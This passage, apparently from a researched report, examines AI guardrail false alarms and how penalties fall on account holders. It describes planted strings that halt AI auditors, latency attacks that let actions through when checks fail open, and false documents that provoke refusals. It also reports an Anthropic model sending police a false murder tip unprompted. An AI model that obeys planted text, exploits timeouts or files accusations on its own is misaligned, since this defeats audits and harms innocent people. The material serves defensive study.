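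The most worrying use may be against automated inspections. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the string can stop an AI auditor before it runs any checks, and that the record may look as if the audit finished normally. A company could put the string in a document it has to submit, and the lack of findings might be mistaken for a clean result. Software that manages such audits should treat every refusal as an error that somebody has to investigate.

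Some people plant the string without meaning to attack anyone. *Blocking Claude* describes a website owner's experiments with using it to make Claude end conversations in which it reads the site's pages. Malware authors have also used it, according to security researcher Nick Frichette, whose page lists the technique as patched by May 2026. A developer can avoid the problem by making test strings work only in a special test mode, and never in text the model has fetched from elsewhere.

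### How one text stops a long task

A guardrail can be very accurate on each check and still interrupt many tasks. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions and a task needs 50 checks, the chance that it stops the task at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%,

assuming that the mistakes are independent and that one block ends the task. For a task with 500 checks, the chance is 39%. To stop fewer than 1% of 50-check tasks, the guardrail would need a false-block rate of about 0.02%.

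If planted text blocks half of the checks that see it, the chance of at least one block within five checks is

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%.

The agent only has to read the bad page once for this to happen, because the text stays in its record of the task and the guardrail processes it at each of the next five actions. However, a guardrail that treats similar actions alike might block half of the tasks at the first check and not block the others at all.

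An operator who watches only the overall share of tasks that stop could easily miss the attack. If one task in 1,000 runs into the planted text and stops, that share rises only from 4.88% to 4.97%. If the operator instead calculates the share for each page and file the agent had read, a page with a rate near 100% will stand out.

### When the check does not finish

Zhou and colleagues found in June 2026 that planted text can also slow a guardrail down. In the worst case, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal.

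The operator has to decide what the agent does when a guardrail check takes too long. A fail-open system lets the action go ahead, so an attacker who can cause a delay can bypass the guardrail. A fail-closed system blocks the action, so the delay causes a false positive, which may be what the attacker wanted.

Zhou and colleagues tested failing open and failing closed on an AI shopping agent, with a 30-second limit on each check. When the system failed open, the agent completed six of ten tasks, but it paid for an order after ten of its checks had timed out. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks. The agent had completed five tasks without any attack, but the difference between five and six means very little with so few tasks. The unreviewed payment is a better reason to worry about failing open.

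An operator can set different rules for different actions when a guardrail check times out. The agent can usually go ahead with a product search, since a search does little harm, but payments, deletions and messages to other people should be blocked until the user approves them. This works only if approval requests are rare, because someone who gets thirty a day will soon approve them all without reading them.

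When a check times out, the service could also run it again without the text the agent fetched most recently. If the second check finishes normally, that text probably caused the delay, and the service can exclude it and continue.

A long delay can also affect other people. In one test, several agents shared a guardrail, and one agent that had read a planted text kept the others waiting for about two minutes. Giving each task its own limit on time and computing power would limit the harm to others, but the attacked task would still have to be either allowed through unchecked or blocked.

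Buying a more capable guardrail may not help. Zhou and colleagues report that stronger models can take even longer because they follow the planted text's structure more faithfully. The paper's results are mixed, though. In the shopping test, the planted text slowed GPT-4o mini about 28-fold but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only about 7-fold.

Planted text also caused ordinary false alarms. In a test on coding tasks, the guardrail never rated a harmless action as high risk until the researchers planted text in the project's files. It then rated some harmless actions as high risk, which would have blocked legitimate work. Such text can stay in a shared project for months and affect every developer whose agent reads it.

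### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The best way to limit the damage is probably to check the user's request separately from the text the agent has fetched. If the request is harmless and only a fetched passage triggers the guardrail, the service can remove the passage and continue with the request. It can do the same for a real attack, such as a web page that tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. In both cases the user has done nothing wrong, and the agent is better off without the passage.

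The assistant should drop the planted review but keep the knife shop's description and price. Discarding the whole page because of one review would give the competitor what he wanted.

Checking each piece separately can miss a danger that appears only when the pieces are combined. "Follow the steps in this file" is a harmless request, and each step may look harmless too. The guardrail therefore still has to examine the final action in context, but it can do so without the passages the service has already removed.

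A system that answers from documents could try each document on its own. If four documents lead to an answer and the fifth leads to a refusal, the operator should look more closely at the fifth, for instance by checking whether a court order it cites exists. Li and colleagues did not test this defence, and with five documents it would take about five times as many calls to the model.

### Asking a second model

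Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* now advises developers to retry refused requests on a fallback model. How much this helps against an attack depends on how often the attack also makes the fallback model refuse.

| Attack | Success on the model it was made for | Success on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Short inserted text | 98.8% (Llama Guard 3) | 65.8% (Llama Guard 2), 0.7% (GPT-4o) |
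| Altered image | 76% to 86% | 0.7% to 3.7% |
| False document | 78% (Llama 3 8B) | 83% (GPT-5.2) |

A second model from a different family should therefore catch nearly all false alarms caused by altered images and many caused by nonsense text. A newer version of the same guardrail is a poor choice because it may share the weakness.

Asking a second model to review refusals barely helps against false documents if that model reads the same document. Li and colleagues added a step that checked whether each refusal was justified. On GPT-5.2, it reduced the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on each of the three sets of questions, because the document gave the checker a plausible reason to agree. The second model should see the user's question without the suspect text.

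Requiring two models to agree before blocking anything reduces false alarms but also lets more harm through, as does requiring two fingerprinting systems to agree. That trade-off may be acceptable for minor risks. For a request to help build a weapon, an alarm from one model should be enough to pause the task while a person reviews it.

### Testing for false alarms as well as missed harms

A developer can make almost any guardrail look good by measuring only missed harmful requests or only false alarms. A model that blocks everything, for example, misses no harmful requests. Shafran and colleagues argue that resistance to planted documents should count as a safety measure in its own right, since the usual scores tend to reward the caution that attackers exploit.

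The simplest test is to run the same harmless tasks twice, once as they are and once with text planted in a page or file that the agent has to read. The difference in how many tasks the guardrail blocks shows how vulnerable the system is. The developer should also run a set of harmful tasks each time, to check that a fix for false alarms hasn't made the guardrail let harmful tasks through.

The planted texts should include plausible false information as well as nonsense. A guardrail tested only against 2024 methods could pass easily and still fail against the documents Li and colleagues wrote. Tests should also cover the whole system, including its time limits and retries, because a guardrail that takes 12 minutes to give the right answer has still failed.

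Guardrails for long tasks need an even larger test set than platform classifiers do. Showing with about 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 0.02% would take 15,000 varied checks without a false block. Software can run these checks, and the developer should repeat them whenever the guardrail changes.

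## Who bears the penalty when an AI guardrail raises an alarm

A false alarm from a guardrail can harm someone more than a single blocked answer would. AI companies count flagged requests, suspend accounts with too many, and report a few users to the police. The person they penalise may not have written the text that caused the alarm.

Suppose the knife shop runs a customer-service chatbot on an AI company's model. Customers write their prompts under the shop's account, so if one of them keeps asking how to make a poison, the AI company may count every request against the shop.

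### How flags add up

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company treats developers who build products on its models. Software sorts their requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI does not state how many flags this takes, or mention a human review before the organisation loses access.

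Counting flags for a whole organisation disadvantages developers of popular products. Suppose an app has 10,000 customers who each send 20 requests a day, and the guardrail wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. The developer would get 140 false flags a week even if every request is harmless. Someone sending 20 requests a day from a private account would get one false flag every 500 days on average. Measuring the share of requests flagged would be fairer to the developer, but it could hide one determined abuser among thousands of ordinary customers.

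When software flags a ChatGPT conversation for possible violence, trained staff assess it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

Lesser violations may bring only a warning, but a false warning can still affect later penalties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists past violations among the factors that determine a penalty. In sergeykomlev's forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who contested a warning reports that OpenAI let it stand.

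### Bans and appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (previous edition of the same page).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
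| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Banned users appealed about as often as before, but their success rate tripled. Anthropic may have banned more users by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

The figures don't show how many bans began with a false alarm from a guardrail. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country or breaking its terms of service, and the totals don't separate these grounds. Many of the 11.4 million accounts may have belonged to spammers, who have little reason to appeal. Still, if most of the 42,000 reversals corrected mistakes, Anthropic wrongly locked out a large number of people.

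A user has to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, which could be a problem for someone whose account has been hijacked. Users banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they don't have to lose their work.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate tables for the EU, but it counts warnings as suspensions in them, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Some of the people in the suspension figures may never have lost access.

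### When somebody else wrote the text

An account holder can be innocent even when the guardrail correctly flags text as dangerous. The evidence differs depending on who wrote the text.

| Author of the flagged text | Evidence to look for | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of the account holder's app | The flags come from one customer | Block that customer |
| A stranger whose web page an agent read | The user's own request is harmless, and other people's agents raise alarms on the same page | Exclude the page and penalise nobody |
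| A thief using a stolen key or password | Unfamiliar devices, user IDs or volumes of traffic | Replace the key and cancel the flags |
| Someone else at the owner's computer | The owner's account of who had access, and a sudden change in use | Pause the account and ask the owner |
| The account holder | The user typed the request and reworded it after a refusal | Warn or ban the account holder |

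A developer whose API key is stolen may get a warning for what the thief did. The key is a code that lets the developer's software use the model, so anyone who steals it can send requests in the developer's name. One version of OpenAI's help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists misuse of API keys as a possible reason for a warning, and another version advises customers to check that only authorised people have access.

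One developer complains in *Banned with no communication/transparency even after implementing moderation endpoint* that OpenAI banned him over a user ID that did not exist in his database, and that the company ignored three emails. He suspected a bug, but the unfamiliar ID could also mean that someone else was using his key. OpenAI could have distinguished the two by checking which key and network address the requests came from.

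The knife shop's competitor could pose as a customer of its chatbot, or plant text where the shop's AI agent would read it. If the AI company blamed the shop for the resulting flags, the shop could lose the chatbot. This risk is inferred from how the penalties work, and there appears to be no documented case of someone framing a rival or critic through an AI service. It is more plausible because strangers have got pages removed from social networks by posting banned material on them.

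Mass reporting should be less useful against AI accounts, because most conversations are private and strangers can't report what they haven't seen. Still, OpenAI accepts reports about chats that users have shared, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, and Anthropic uses reports alongside its own detection, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

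Framing could also go unrecognised. A developer who receives a warning may not learn which text caused it, and would probably suspect a careless customer before a competitor. For most shops, losing a chatbot is less damaging than losing an Instagram page, so attackers have less reason to try. A company whose whole product depends on one AI model would be a more attractive target.

### Identifiers for each end user

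A developer can reduce the risk to the whole account by attaching to each request a code that shows which customer sent it. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and recommends it but doesn't require it. If OpenAI is highly confident that one customer has broken its rules, it can block that customer's identifier and leave the others working.

In the example of the app with 140 false flags a week, identifiers would make the pattern much clearer. If the mistakes were independent, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that even one of the 10,000 innocent customers got three false flags in the same week. A customer with 30 flags would stand out immediately. (Mistakes are not always independent, since a chemistry teacher may ask similar questions every day.)

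Services that pass requests on to several AI companies also support these identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that can receive them. OpenRouter's *User tracking* says that requests without an identifier share a single identity for the whole account. A block meant for one abusive customer could then affect every customer served through that account.

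A mistaken block can also be permanent, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. The developer could give the customer a new one, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked people from returning under new accounts. An innocent customer may therefore have no proper way to return, and may not know that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI should make these blocks reversible before relying on them more.

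Identifiers also reduce privacy because they let the AI company connect a person's requests over time. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI tells developers to hash the username or email address, converting it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. This protection is limited, because someone who already has a list of email addresses can hash each one the same way and look for a match.

A random code for each customer is safer if only the developer keeps the list linking codes to names. Even then, the authorities could get the conversations from the AI company and the name from the developer. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It reports 146 government requests for content and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026.

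For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session code instead. This reveals less about a person's habits, but an abuser can escape a block by starting a new session. The app's own server should attach whichever code the developer uses, because if the customer's browser supplied it, one customer could send forbidden requests under another's code.

### Assigning blame for flagged text

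An AI company that wants to penalise the right person could proceed as follows.

1. **Record where the flagged text came from.** It could be the user's typing, an uploaded file, a web page, another program, the developer's instructions or the model's own reply. The company should save the passage at once, since a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.
2. **Check the user's words without the material the model read.** If the alarm disappears, the user should not get a strike. If the user pasted the text in, a reviewer should check why, because someone who has received a threatening letter may want help understanding it.
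3. **Count separate events, not alarms.** Because planted text can trigger the guardrail repeatedly during one task, twenty alarms caused by one page should count as one event.
4. **Find out who controlled the account.** Login records, key use and customer identifiers can show whether the account holder sent the request.
5. **Look for a second kind of evidence before a ban.** Another guardrail reading the same passage doesn't count, because the same planted text could mislead both.
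6. **Have a person decide whether to contact the authorities.** That person needs the whole conversation and the results of the earlier steps.

The fifth step makes a large difference when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to serious abusers, and the guardrail repeatedly flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of the innocent accounts. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts, or 8%, belong to abusers. A second kind of evidence, such as typed attempts to get around a refusal, might exist for 80% of the flagged abusers and 2% of the flagged innocent users. If the company bans only accounts that have both repeated flags and this second kind of evidence, it bans 72 abusers and about 20 innocent people, so 78% of its bans are correct.

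The rule would spare 18 of the abusers the guardrail flagged from a ban, but the company can still block their dangerous requests and watch for further evidence. It should also review the 20 innocent cases on appeal, because even two kinds of evidence can be wrong.

Abusers will try to exploit the second step. A user could put a forbidden request on his own website, tell his agent to follow the instructions there, and blame the page. The guardrail should block the action whoever wrote the instructions. Before clearing the user, the company should check whether he controls the site and whether his agent keeps visiting similar pages.

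Keeping these records means storing more of what people read and write. A company can limit the intrusion by saving only the flagged passage and the text around it, and deleting both once the appeal period ends. False alarms also use up reviewers' time, which delays genuine cases.

### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not disclose how many led to arrests, how many concerned a specific victim, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including bans or referrals by country.

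OpenAI contacts the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. One referral concerned a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written summary, credits an automated system with reporting him to the FBI, but OpenAI's stated procedure is for trained staff to review what the software flags before any referral.

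In a less settled case, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026 after OpenAI told the FBI about nearly two months of messages, which police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack others. At his home they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September, according to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026). He denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

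OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина*, a reprint of the BBC's report. The criminal lawyer Maíra Fernandes argued that the whole conversation was needed to judge whether the chatbot had steered him or merely responded. When someone may have framed a user, the police should also receive the chatbot's replies, along with the source of any pasted or fetched text and the evidence of who was using the account.

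Companies may also alert families. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would notify parents when a linked teenager's account broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). If a brother or classmate broke the rules while borrowing the teenager's phone, the teenager could be blamed.

AI agents should not send accusations to the authorities on their own. In October 2026, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder and that they did not learn this for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). A false tip can waste investigators' time whatever its cause, though nothing suggests that anyone used the model to frame a suspect.

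### When waiting is more dangerous

The strongest evidence for acting quickly comes from Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account for possible violent misuse but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 she killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI later found she had a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

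Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings, but a ban does little to protect the public from someone who can open another account or act without a chatbot. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to report credible threats sooner, even if the user had not named a target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), the head of Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, said the law should require AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks must. Yahoo's security chief replied that this could turn companies into agents of the government and make their searches unconstitutional. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police. A legal duty to report would probably also make companies report doubtful cases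 to protect themselves, much as deadlines for removing illegal posts encourage platforms to remove lawful ones.

The response to an urgent threat to life should not wait for the second kind of evidence that a ban requires, because the police are better placed to find that evidence. Software can immediately block the dangerous answer and pause the account, since both steps are reversible. A trained person should then read the conversation within minutes, at any hour, and call the police if the threat looks credible.

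How many mistaken referrals are acceptable depends on what the police do next. If nine out of ten people referred would never have hurt anyone, a brief visit to each of them might be acceptable if it meant stopping the tenth. Holding each of the nine in custody for fifty-four days would be much harder to justify.
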